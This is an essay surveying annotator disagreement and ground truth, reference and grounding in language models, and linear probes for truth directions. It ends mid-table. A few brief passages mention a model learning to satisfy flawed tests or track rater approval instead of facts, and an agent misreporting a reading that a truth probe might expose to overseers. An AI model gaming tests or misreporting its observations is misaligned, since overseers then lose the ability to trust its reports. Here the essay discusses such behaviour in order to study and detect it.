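Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 500 pairs of sentences from five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. Removing unreliable raters and unusable answers left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. For most pairs, the second model predicted the held-out ratings no better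 than the first, but where the two differed, the second nearly always did better. On those pairs, people had split into groups, and a new sample of raters split in much the same way. Disagreement also persisted when raters saw more or less context.

Readers can disagree about whether "some of the guests left" means that some of them stayed. A logician would say no, because the sentence is still true if everyone left. But many readers would say yes, because people don't usually say "some" when they mean "all". Averaging the two answers produces a label that represents neither group.

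Whether the logician is right depends on the task. In formal logic, one sentence follows from another if it is true in every possible situation in which the other is true, and by that definition "some stayed" does not follow. Researchers in language processing have mostly used a looser definition, under which a sentence follows if a typical human reader would infer that it is most likely true. This definition makes human readers the standard, so if they reliably disagree, the dataset should record their disagreement as the fact.

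Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, calls differences between annotators' labels "human label variation", a more neutral term than "disagreement", which can suggest that somebody must be wrong. The term also covers questions with several plausible answers. Plank argues that this variation affects models' data, training and evaluation, and lists public datasets that keep every annotator's label.

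### "Truth is a lie"

Aroyo and Welty list seven "myths" of annotation, including the beliefs that each example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, that experts are better and that labels stay valid forever. Their alternative, "crowd truth", counts how many annotators chose each answer. A sentence is clear if everyone gives the same answer and probably vague or ambiguous if the answers are scattered. In their experiments with medical sentences, the pattern of answers stabilised at about 15 annotators per sentence.

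Medical experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences. Where they did agree, the crowd's most popular answer matched theirs 95% of the time. One sentence said that a physician was the first to identify "the relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked it as saying that haemophilia causes the disease, because they knew that it does. Lay annotators read the sentence more literally and marked no relation.

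Aroyo and Welty's results support the claim that many sentences have more than one reasonable reading. The haemophilia example does not support their broader conclusion that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative", and most closely related to agreement and consensus. The experts were right about the disease, and the lay annotators were right that the sentence didn't state a cause. They had answered different questions, and each question seems to have a definite answer. Aroyo and Welty also publish accuracy scores of 0.81 for the crowd and 0.79 for the experts, and it is hard to see how experts can be 79% accurate if only agreement makes an answer correct.

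### Weak and strong perspectivism

Perspectivism is the view that disagreement between annotators can be information worth keeping, as well as noise to average out. Its supporters don't always define its weak and strong versions the same way. According to Sirotkina, weak perspectivists assume that a correct answer exists and that some annotators come closer to it, so they weight the annotators and still produce one label. Strong perspectivists assume that several answers can be valid, and train the model to predict the whole distribution or a separate answer for each group. For Khurana and colleagues, weak perspectivism considers several perspectives only during annotation, while strong perspectivism carries them through to the model's output. A team that believes several answers are valid but has to ship a product that gives only one would be weakly perspectivist by Khurana and colleagues'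 definition, but wouldn't fit either of Sirotkina's well.

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect label every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. They then compared language models trained on the majority label, on the distribution of votes, or on each annotator's votes separately.

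The overall score against the majority labels hardly changed. Training on the distribution brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. Neither that method nor the separate predictions reliably identified which comments were contested. GPT‑5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model also tested in the study, had an overall score fairly close to those of the specially trained models. But it over-flagged material such as religious advice on modest dress, while the trained models tended to miss implied sexism. The overall score doesn't show this difference, which would matter to a moderator.

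The results modestly support keeping every label, but give weaker support for training on them. This may be partly because three annotators are too few. If 70% of a population would call a comment sexist, three people chosen at random will still be unanimous 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), so many contested comments would look settled. The annotators were also not a random sample. All nine were between 20 and 31, and after an early pilot Bazaid and Zubiaga required them to be citizens of the country concerned who were born and lived there. This was a reasonable way to find people who knew the dialect, but it also limited whose views of sexism the dataset would record.

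Strong perspectivists often replace a disputed question, such as "Is this comment offensive?", with a factual one, such as "How would these people label it?" Sirotkina's own model, which she trained on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults, predicts how groups such as Democratic women and Republican men will rate a picture. A prediction is wrong if a survey finds that the group rates the picture differently. The survey result doesn't depend on the model, it is stable once someone specifies the date and the population, and anyone can check it. But we can't learn from it whether the raters were right, which is usually what we want to know about a factual question.

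### Who decides, and who does the work?

In *Truth Machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) criticise the phrase "ground truth" for sounding objective. They argue that it suggests facts someone merely observed, when developers have already decided how to divide up reality, what problem to solve and what a good answer looks like. Their main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained on the preferences of 40 English-speaking workers. These workers often disagreed, and Munn and colleagues point out that people with different backgrounds will have different ideas of what is true or helpful. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), reviewing annotation research from 2020 to 2025, similarly call treating disagreement as noise a "positivistic fallacy".

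The criticism fairly describes how developers make labels, but labels are more than decisions, as one of the critics' own examples shows. They say a model trained only on European texts from before 1500 would output the claim that the sun goes round the earth. Every annotator of the time might have labelled that claim true, and the label would still have been wrong. They also warn that a model can reproduce a popular myth because so many people have repeated it. Both examples are objections to treating consensus as truth, so they count against Aroyo and Welty's theory of truth as much as against the traditional gold label.

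In *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, Valette (2024) similarly accuses perspectivists of mistaking sincerity for truth. An annotator who calls a comment offensive may be sincerely reporting her reaction, which tells us something about her but not necessarily about the comment. He notes that only one of Aroyo and Welty's seven myths concerns truth and that the others are criticisms of method. He also links perspectivism to the postmodern idea that all truths are equal. This link seems unfair, since he concedes that perspectivists don't claim to offer alternative scientific truths. Sirotkina says explicitly that strong perspectivism does not deny ground truth for factual tasks.

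Valette also objects that annotation is tedious, badly paid and sometimes distressing, and that preserving every annotator's vote doesn't change that. This is an ethical point, but working conditions also affect the data. Some of the variation that perspectivists preserve may come from exhaustion, and researchers can't detect this from a dataset that records each annotator's age and gender but not how long she had been working. Valette would rather use texts that come with their own labels, such as reviews with ratings. The person who wrote the review also gave the rating, so nobody has to guess her verdict.

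Perspectivism also faces a practical objection. A moderator must either remove a comment or leave it up, and a 70/30 split among annotators does not determine which. The split does help the moderator see whom the decision will disappoint, which a single label would not.

### When the answer key is wrong

The perspectivist literature is mostly about questions on which reasonable people disagree. But developers also keep finding errors in answer keys for questions that have definite answers, and those errors do not require a new theory of truth.

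SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, uses automatic tests to decide whether a model's solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems, just over a quarter of the benchmark, that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require a function name that the task never mentioned. The rate for the whole benchmark may be lower, since OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. But even if all the other tests were sound, about one problem in six would be flawed. Another benchmark, FrontierMath, consists of very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research institute behind it, issued a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

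In both cases, the auditors could check the answer key against something else. A programmer can compare a rejected solution with the task description and run the code, and a mathematician can work through the proof. Auditors can find an error in a key only if something other than the key settles the answer. The error does more damage when developers also use the test to train a model, because the model learns to satisfy the test.

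In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) made correcting the answer key a routine. They wanted to test programs that check the claims in long, AI-written research reports. PhD-level specialists labelled claims in their own fields, and about a quarter of these claims were hidden tests with known answers. Huang and colleagues made most of the tests by inserting an error, such as a false citation or a reversed cause, into a real sentence. Working alone, the specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden tests right.

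Huang and colleagues then let AI models challenge the labels. When a model's verdict differs from the current key, the model submits it with evidence. An auditor, in this case one of the specialists, compares the evidence with the reasoning behind the existing label and accepts or rejects the change. The model receives a score only after the key has been updated. Over four rounds with increasingly capable models, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden items rose to 90.9%.

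Huang and colleagues describe the resulting ground truth as an evolving consensus, but they could measure the improvement only because the hidden answers stayed fixed. Someone had planted the errors and knew what they were. Without those fixed items, no one could have told whether the specialists came to agree with the models because the models were right or because they were persuasive. The hidden items also covered relatively narrow claims, so accuracy on broader ones could be lower. A model that helps revise the answer key could also end up grading itself, which the human auditor guards against. Huang and colleagues also tried an AI auditor, which they say judged the disputes successfully, but using one makes the fixed items even more important.

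### When is one label enough?

Anyone making a dataset can start by asking what, apart from the annotators' votes, would show that a label is wrong. If the answer is a measurement, a document, a proof or a working program, then one label is warranted, and checking that evidence is the way to resolve disagreements. For example, an accurate thermometer reading is the correct label for a temperature even if most annotators disagree with it. If nobody has checked yet, the right label is "unknown" rather than the majority's guess.

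If there is nothing else to consult, the question itself may need repair. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, offer a way to find out before anyone commits to gold labels. They break each category into yes-or-no criteria and have several annotators apply every criterion to every item. If annotators keep splitting on a criterion among the items where it seems to apply, its boundary may be unclear. If criteria from different categories keep applying to the same item, the categories overlap. Rair and colleagues tested an expert-designed scheme that sorted sentences in commercial documents by the kind of benefit they claimed, with exactly one category per sentence. Nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one. For example, a sentence can claim that a machine is both cheaper and safer. Voting cannot find a single correct category for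 such a sentence, but allowing two labels solves the problem.

Annotators will sometimes disagree even when they are rested, have the context and understand the question in the same way. A single label may still be justified if a rule with some recognised authority applies, such as a law or a website's policy. The label then records whether the comment breaks the rule, and it can be wrong if the annotator misread the comment or the rule. Otherwise the dataset should keep the distribution of answers and include a description of who gave them. For the comment "Typical woman driver", the question "Does it mention women?" needs one label. "Does it break the site's rule against demeaning generalisations about women?" probably needs one too, though the site may have to clarify the rule. The answers to "Is it offensive?" should stay at seven to three, with a note on who the ten annotators were.

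## Whether a model's words refer to the world

Checking a model's claim against a measurement assumes that the claim is about the thing measured. If a model outputs "The clinic's refrigerator is at 5°C" and a thermometer inside the refrigerator reads 12°C, the reading contradicts the claim only if "the clinic's refrigerator" refers to the one the thermometer is in. Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for, as between "Paris" and Paris. If a model's words refer to nothing, its claims can't be false, though they can still mislead people who read them as English.

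Whether a model's words refer to the world is a narrower question than whether the model understands what it says. Most philosophers who think a model's words can refer make no claim about understanding.

### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters leads only to other strings, never to a horse or a river. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his argument roughly as follows.

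1. A symbolic AI system has access only to symbols, which it manipulates according to their shapes.
2. Relations among symbols do not connect any of them to things in the world.
3. So the symbols have no meaning of their own, only the meaning people give them when they interpret the output.

Harnad was criticizing the rule-based AI of his day. He thought engineers could solve the symbol grounding problem by tying symbols to representations built from sensory input, and he expected neural networks to supply these representations. Language models are neural networks, but a model trained only on text has no sensory input to tie its words to.

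Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself.

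1. The octopus, like a language model, learns only from linguistic form, the strings themselves.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which for Bender and Koller is what the speaker intends to communicate.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to recover that relation.
4. So neither the octopus nor a language model can learn meaning from form.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly. This counts against the prediction, but the argument would apply equally to an octopus that answered perfectly.

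### Inheriting reference from other speakers

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply that a model's training text is more than form, because people wrote it while talking about things. They compare ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with Luke, who is taking a logic class and texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result.

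Luke has never met Peano, and the only thing of substance he believes about him is false. If "Peano" in his message referred to whoever fits his belief, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. It refers to Peano because Luke picked the name up from people whose use of it goes back through other people to Peano. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this account of names famous.

Hilary Putnam made a similar case for other words. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but someone who points at an elm and says "That's a beech" has still made a mistake. Her word "beech" refers to beeches because she defers to people who can tell the two apart. Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, speakers on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water",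 but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

If reference works this way, a model's word "apple" can refer to apples even though the model has no experience with them. Whether it does depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. One objection is that a speaker must intend, at least implicitly, to use a word as others do, and that a model has no intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that we shouldn't demand more of models than of children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community.

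Their reply doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who asked whether a system could learn the relation between words and things. A system's words can refer even if it hasn't learned that relation. "Peano" in a photocopy of Luke's message still refers to Peano, though the photocopier has learned nothing. This also suggests that a word can inherit reference even if the machine that prints it doesn't belong to any community. But only words that already have a history can inherit reference. If an AI agent finds a fault in a program and gives it a new name, that name has no earlier use to inherit from. If it refers to the fault, that must be because of the agent's own contact with the program.

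### Which kind of grounding matters

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for reference in a model's internal states as well as its words. They distinguish five things that researchers have called "grounding".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Referential | The word "dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | "Dog" and stored sights, sounds and movements |
| Relational | "Dog" and other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
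| Communicative | One speaker's use of "dog" and another's |
| Epistemic | "Dog" and entries in a store of information |

Text-trained models have substantial relational grounding because they learn how words occur together. They also have some epistemic grounding, from attached databases or information stored in their weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds connect representations with one another without explaining how any of them connects with the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant but considers the problem unsolved.

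The argument also applies to models trained on sensory data. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything its wearer sees, hears and does, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But it would still be learning from records of other people's contact with the world, as a language model does, so if a language model has a grounding problem, this network has one too.

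After the final version of their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem* appeared in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière restated their position in a Brains Blog post of the same name. They set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful. Smoke meets only the first condition, so although it carries information about fire, it doesn't represent fire and can't be mistaken. Evolution selected certain neurons in the visual system for detecting edges, so they meet both conditions, and one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

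They think language models can meet both conditions. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. Training a model to give accurate answers then preserves internal states that help it do so, and accuracy depends on the world. More tentatively, they suggest that training a model to predict text may sometimes be enough. Networks trained only to predict moves in a board game have developed internal states that track the position of the pieces and affect their predictions.

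The fine-tuning argument depends on what the training rewards. If human raters decide which answers count as accurate, an internal state that tracks what raters find convincing will earn as much reward as one that tracks the facts, and sometimes more. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's own test, the state might then represent the raters' approval instead of the world. Reynolds cites a related conclusion by Ruyant (2026), that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions rather than the world. The argument is stronger for a model that learns to write code by running it, because whether the program works doesn't depend on a rater's opinion.

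### Thinking without senses

Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen to connect him to other people. He learns to use the screen well and one day writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that he means it, and that when he writes about Peano, he refers to Peano. This suggests that it's possible to refer to things without seeing or touching them. The example is less useful for judging language models, because Izzy is human, and our confidence in him may come from assuming that he has a mind like ours.

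In 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers argued for the more general claim that thought doesn't require senses at all, because there could be a "pure thinker" that had no senses and could still, for example, do mathematics. If he is right, a language model's inability to see doesn't show that it doesn't think. But his argument doesn't show that any existing model thinks, or that a pure thinker could think about cats. A mind with no senses may be able to think about numbers, but to think about cats it presumably needs some connection with them, even an indirect one through other people's words.

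### Is borrowed grounding enough?

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), Floridi, Jia and Tohmé accept that language models benefit from the connection between human words and the world, but deny that this gives the models any grounding of their own. They say that models "circumvent" the grounding problem instead of solving it. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them, to make this argument.

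Their diagram shows the routes from a person's question to claims about the world. She can consult human-written texts and interpret them, or prompt a model and interpret its output. A separate arrow shows her direct experience of the world. For a question *h*, *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) is the set of claims she could draw from reliable texts, and *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) is the set she draws from the model's output. The model's answer is "sound" if *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*), and otherwise it is a hallucination. If she asks what photosynthesis needs, and the texts list light, carbon dioxide and water, then "light and carbon dioxide" is sound though incomplete, while "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is a hallucination. A refusal to answer is also sound, because it yields no claims and the empty set is a subset of every set.

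Floridi and colleagues conclude that any reference the model's words have is derivative, because the model's route has no arrow for experience. But the mathematics doesn't establish this, since they chose which arrows to draw. They also treat camera images and robots' sensor data as more content for the model to process, not as contact with the world. Human vision also relies on signals from the retina, so an intermediary alone can't explain the difference. They appeal to the kind of experience people have, and their argument therefore depends on the claim that grounding requires it. A critic could fairly ask for more support for that claim, especially since Luke needed so little experience to refer to Peano.

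They also acknowledge that their definition of hallucination measures whether the texts support an output, not whether it is true. A model that repeats a mistake in the texts therefore counts as sound. In one of their examples, a shopping company's chatbot answers a programming question with correct code, and this counts as a hallucination because the company's documents don't cover programming. They argue that hallucinations are inevitable because an ungrounded model cannot distinguish what is true from what is merely plausible. Whether a model's internal states separate the two is an empirical question that research on truth directions tries to answer.

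The disagreement with Mandelkern and Linzen makes little difference in the refrigerator example. Both sides think the model's word refers to the thing through human speakers, and this derivative reference is enough to make the report of 5°C false.

### Common ground without facts

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) makes a different complaint, that language models have no common ground with their users. Linguists use "common ground" to mean what the participants in a conversation assume they share. In Worden's account, it consists of facts about their surroundings ("there is a fire") and about one another's minds ("she knows there is a fire"). If Ann tells Bob "He will come" when Fred is the only other person in sight, Bob can infer from the common ground that "he" is Fred. If Bob replies "We'll set off then", Ann knows that "then" means when Fred arrives. Each keeps a version of the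 common ground, and they repair it when the versions diverge.

Worden argues that language models can't establish common ground because it consists of facts and models have only patterns of words. He attributes many of their failures, including hallucinations, to this lack. On his account, a model that invents something in a factual discussion has no representation of the understanding that both sides will stick to the truth.

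The argument uses "fact" in two senses. On the usual philosophical views, facts are not things in people's heads. Worden himself says that Ann and Bob have internal representations of the common ground, so his premise has to be that models have no stable representations of facts. This is an empirical claim, and he offers little evidence for it. The research on board games counts against it, at least in a narrow domain. Worden says that a language model cannot complete a game of chess within the rules, but in August 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final of a chess tournament for general-purpose models. Another entrant in that tournament did lose its match because it kept proposing illegal moves.

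Worden also argues that a neural network could never provide reliable common ground, because nobody can give a manageable theory of how one works. But we have no such theory of the human brain either, and people still share common ground. The argument may show that engineers can't prove a network will keep track of a conversation, but it doesn't show that a network can't do so.

A weaker version of Worden's complaint seems right. A model receives the conversation as text, so it can work out who "he" is if someone has mentioned Fred, but not if Fred is standing in the doorway and nobody has typed his name. As Worden says, people readily treat anything that converses as if it had a mind, so a user may assume that the model shares much more of her situation than it does. When she asks whether "the fridge" is cold enough, she may not notice that she hasn't said which fridge she means or what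 is inside.

### Cats and cherries

Another of Putnam's arguments explains why text alone can't settle what words refer to, even if every sentence in it is true. In a world that contains only a furry cat and a red cherry, the sentences "The cat is furry" and "The cherry is red" are both true. If we swapped what "the cat" and "the cherry" refer to, we could reinterpret "furry" and "red" so that both sentences stayed true.

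| Expression | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the cat" | the cat | the cherry |
| "the cherry" | the cherry | the cat |
| "is furry" | applies to the cat | applies to the cherry |
| "is red" | applies to the cherry | applies to the cat |
| "is heavier than" | relates the cat to the cherry | relates the cherry to the cat |

"The cat is furry" is true on the usual interpretation and also on the swapped one, because there "the cat" refers to the cherry and "is furry" applies to it. "The cat is red" is false on both, and "The cat is heavier than the cherry" is true on both.

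This works for any number of objects. Let π be any reshuffling that sends each object to one object, with no two sent to the same object and none left out. If a name used to refer to *a*, let it now refer to π(*a*), and let each predicate now apply to π(*a*) exactly when it used to apply to *a*. Every simple sentence then keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep theirs too, because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. So do sentences with "every" and "some", because the reshuffling leaves the same objects in the world.

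In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam went further and reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world, while the sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation. So even a complete list of which sentences would be true in which situations would not determine what the words refer to. Training on more text would not determine this either, because the reinterpretation also covers each new sentence.

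One response is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word. In the 1980s, David Lewis proposed another, that words refer to natural kinds or properties where possible. If we reinterpreted "cat" by swapping one cat for a cherry, the word would apply to that cherry and all the other cats, which together aren't a natural kind.

Putnam answered that these replies are "just more theory". Suppose we add the sentence "'Cat' refers to the things that cause people to say 'cat'." We can reinterpret "refers" and "cause" in the same way as "furry", so the sentence will be true even if "cat" refers to cherries.

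Lewis replied that Putnam had misunderstood the proposal. On the causal view, the causal relation itself fixes reference, not our acceptance of a sentence about it. Hot water warms a thermometer however anyone interprets the word "warms". Putnam thought this made reference mysterious, as if the world itself had chosen the right relation. Lewis seems to have the stronger argument, but defenders of the causal view still have to say which causes determine reference. When a language model prints "cat", the causes include cats, the people who wrote about them and the program that collected the text. Mandelkern and Linzen would identify the referent by the history of a community's use of the word, and Coelho Mollo and Millière by what training selected the model's internal states to track.

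Either way, the answer to Putnam lies outside the text, which is a problem for the view that relations among words are enough for reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) holds that reference in models, if it arises at all, does so because human practice leaves traces in the relations among words, which training turns into stable numerical relations. That can be right only if the causal link to human practice helps determine what the words refer to, since the numerical relations would stay the same if the words' referents were swapped.

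Relations between words can still help determine what they refer to, once something else has fixed what a few of them refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who showed the language model GPT‑3 the numerical codes for some colours and asked it for the codes of others. It did well, which suggests that it had learned how colours relate to one another and needed only a few examples to match them to the codes. The experiment shows how fixing the interpretation of a few words could settle the interpretation of many others. It doesn't show that GPT‑3's word "red" refers to red, because the codes are symbols too.

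### What reference would secure

A statement can refer to something in the world and still be false. In Luke's text message, "Peano" referred to Peano, which is why what he said was false. Similarly, when the model reports 5°C for a refrigerator at 12°C, its report is about that refrigerator but is wrong. The model may also give a different answer if the user rewords the question, and Reynolds argues that reference gives it no way to find the mistake.

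Disagreement requires shared reference. A nurse's statement that the refrigerator is too warm and a model's statement that it isn't contradict each other only if both are about the same refrigerator at the same time and use "too warm" in the same sense. A shared notion of fact therefore depends partly on reference to shared objects. Reference also allows a fact that doesn't depend on the model to make the model's claim false.

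A word in a model's output can also refer to one thing while the internal state that produced it tracks another. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model's internal states may have partly "alien" contents, which track features of the world that are useful for prediction or reward but don't match human concepts. The word "safe" could then have its ordinary English meaning, inherited from generations of speakers, while the internal state behind it tracked something else, such as whether earlier raters had objected. A reader who knew the word's meaning would understand the claim but not know what the model had responded to in making it.

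## Whether models represent truth internally, and how stably

A model can report 5°C for a refrigerator at 12°C even if something in its activations separates true statements from false ones. If researchers could find that signal, overseers could compare a model's reports with what it represents internally. This might expose an agent that received the correct reading and wrote down a different one. The signal couldn't replace a second thermometer, because a model with no information about the refrigerator can't represent its temperature.

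Researchers look for an internal representation of truth with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations.

### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) train a probe on one layer at a time.

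1. They run statements labelled true or false through the model and save the list for the final token, since by then the model has processed the whole statement.
2. They subtract the average of all the saved lists from each one, which gives a centred list *h* for each statement.
3. The probe has a list of weights *w*, as long as *h*. It multiplies each number in *h* by the matching weight and adds up the results to get a score, *w*·*h*.
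4. It turns the score into a probability that the statement is true, *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*w*·*h*</sup>).
5. Training adjusts *w* to reduce the penalty, which is −ln *p* for true statements and −ln(1 − *p*) for false ones. The language model's own weights don't change.
6. They test the probe on statements that they left out of the training.

The weights *w* define a direction in activation space. Researchers call it a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it.

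Suppose a model represented each token with only two numbers, and four statements produced the activations below. Their average is (3, 3). Suppose also that training ends with *w* = (2, 0).

| Statement | Activation | Centred | Score | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (5, 2) | (2, −1) | 4 | 0.98 |
| Lima is in Peru | (4, 5) | (1, 2) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Lima is in France | (2, 4) | (−1, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
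| Paris is in Peru | (1, 1) | (−2, −2) | −4 | 0.02 |

On a graph, the true statements would lie to the right and the false ones to the left. The second number is higher for Lima than for Paris, so it carries information about the city, which this probe does not use.

Researchers often measure a probe's success by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means that the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. The probe in the table has an AUROC of 1.

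### Nearly truth

The same probe might fail on "Lima is not in France", which is true. If the first number tracks whether the city and country match, and "not" barely changes it, this statement will also score −2, and the probe will give it a 0.12 chance of being true. In that case, the probe got all four training statements right only because the city and country matched in the true ones and not in the false ones.

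In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues found truth-like directions without using labels. They gave a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and searched for a direction along which the two probabilities added up to about 1 and were far from 0.5. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later used labelled statements, such as sentences about cities and countries, and found directions that carried over to other topics and sentence structures.

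Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a probe may find something merely correlated with truth. They showed that some earlier probes failed on negated statements. The objection applies more generally to Burns's method, because many properties besides truth belong to a statement or its negation but not both. Being believed by most people is roughly such a property. A probe that detected it would do well on most quizzes but go wrong where most people share a mistake. Training the probe on labelled statements doesn't help unless they include some popular errors.

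Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the trouble with negation comes from a mixture of two directions: a general one that separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not", and a reversing one that separates affirmative statements correctly but gets negated ones backwards. Poulis and colleagues tracked both across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 0.38 of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had examined, each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction dominated.

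Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities was nearly perfect on other such sentences, but its AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, as in the toy example. By the middle layers, it did well on both. The failure on negation therefore depends partly on which layer researchers probe. Levinstein and Herrmann's more general point still holds, because researchers could not have predicted the failure in the early layers from the probe's score on affirmative sentences.

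### Why training could produce a truth direction

Training to predict text doesn't directly reward a model for separating truths from falsehoods, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to do so. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model can therefore better predict what comes next if it can tell whether the text has been accurate so far.

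They tested the idea on a very small transformer, the type of network used for language models. Each training text had four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. For countries and capitals, a text could be "France Paris Peru Lima". With probability *ρ*, both attributes were correct, and otherwise the program drew both at random. A model that has memorised the capitals should give "Lima" a high probability after "France Paris Peru", but a much lower one after "France Quito Peru".

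If a model doesn't check the first pair, the best probability it can give the correct second attribute is *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of attributes. When *n* is very large, checking lowers the average penalty by −*ρ* ln *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) ln(1 − *ρ*). The reduction is about 0.69 if half the texts are true and about 0.06 if 99% are.

Even at 99%, the models learned to distinguish true texts from false ones, though slowly. They memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training texts and at first predicted them even in false texts. After about 7,500 batches, a probe could suddenly separate the two kinds of text, and at roughly the same time the models began to predict the correct attribute less confidently in false texts.

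In the simplest version, the mechanism depends on cancellation. When the model reaches the second subject, it adds up contributions from the earlier tokens. "France" pushes the sum towards "Paris", and "Paris" pushes it away from "Paris". If the text is true, the two pushes largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. If the text says "Quito" instead, the pushes don't cancel. The model then rescales every vector to the same length, which makes the prediction for the second subject stand out more in the true text. The rescaling also makes true and false texts separable by a straight line.

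Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar effect in a full-sized model, Llama-3-8B, using sentences about which languages people speak. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct completion of a third was about four and a half times lower than after two true ones. Adding the average difference between activations for true and false sentences at one layer raised that probability again.

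Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weaker. In a set of 2,913 news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels generally record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate article about two cancelled meetings would count as containing two falsehoods.

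"Truth" in the toy model means the attribute most often paired with a subject in the training data. If most texts had given Peru's capital as Cusco, the model would have learned to treat "Lima" as the error. The theory explains how a model could acquire something close to a truth direction from text alone, but that direction would depend on what people had written, so it would not be as independent as a reality anchor requires.

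A model can also predict text better if it keeps facts separate from what people believe. Suppose a story says that a man thinks his train leaves at nine, when it left at eight. A model is more likely to predict what he finds on the platform if it tracks when the train left as well as what he believes. This eases the worry that models represent popular opinion rather than truth, although the fact in this example is a fact within a story.

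### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Some researchers have reported that one truth direction works across many subjects, while others have found that probes fail when the subject changes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both are right, because a model can contain some directions that work for every subject and others that work for only a few or one. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using five kinds of true and false statements.

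| Kind of truth | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
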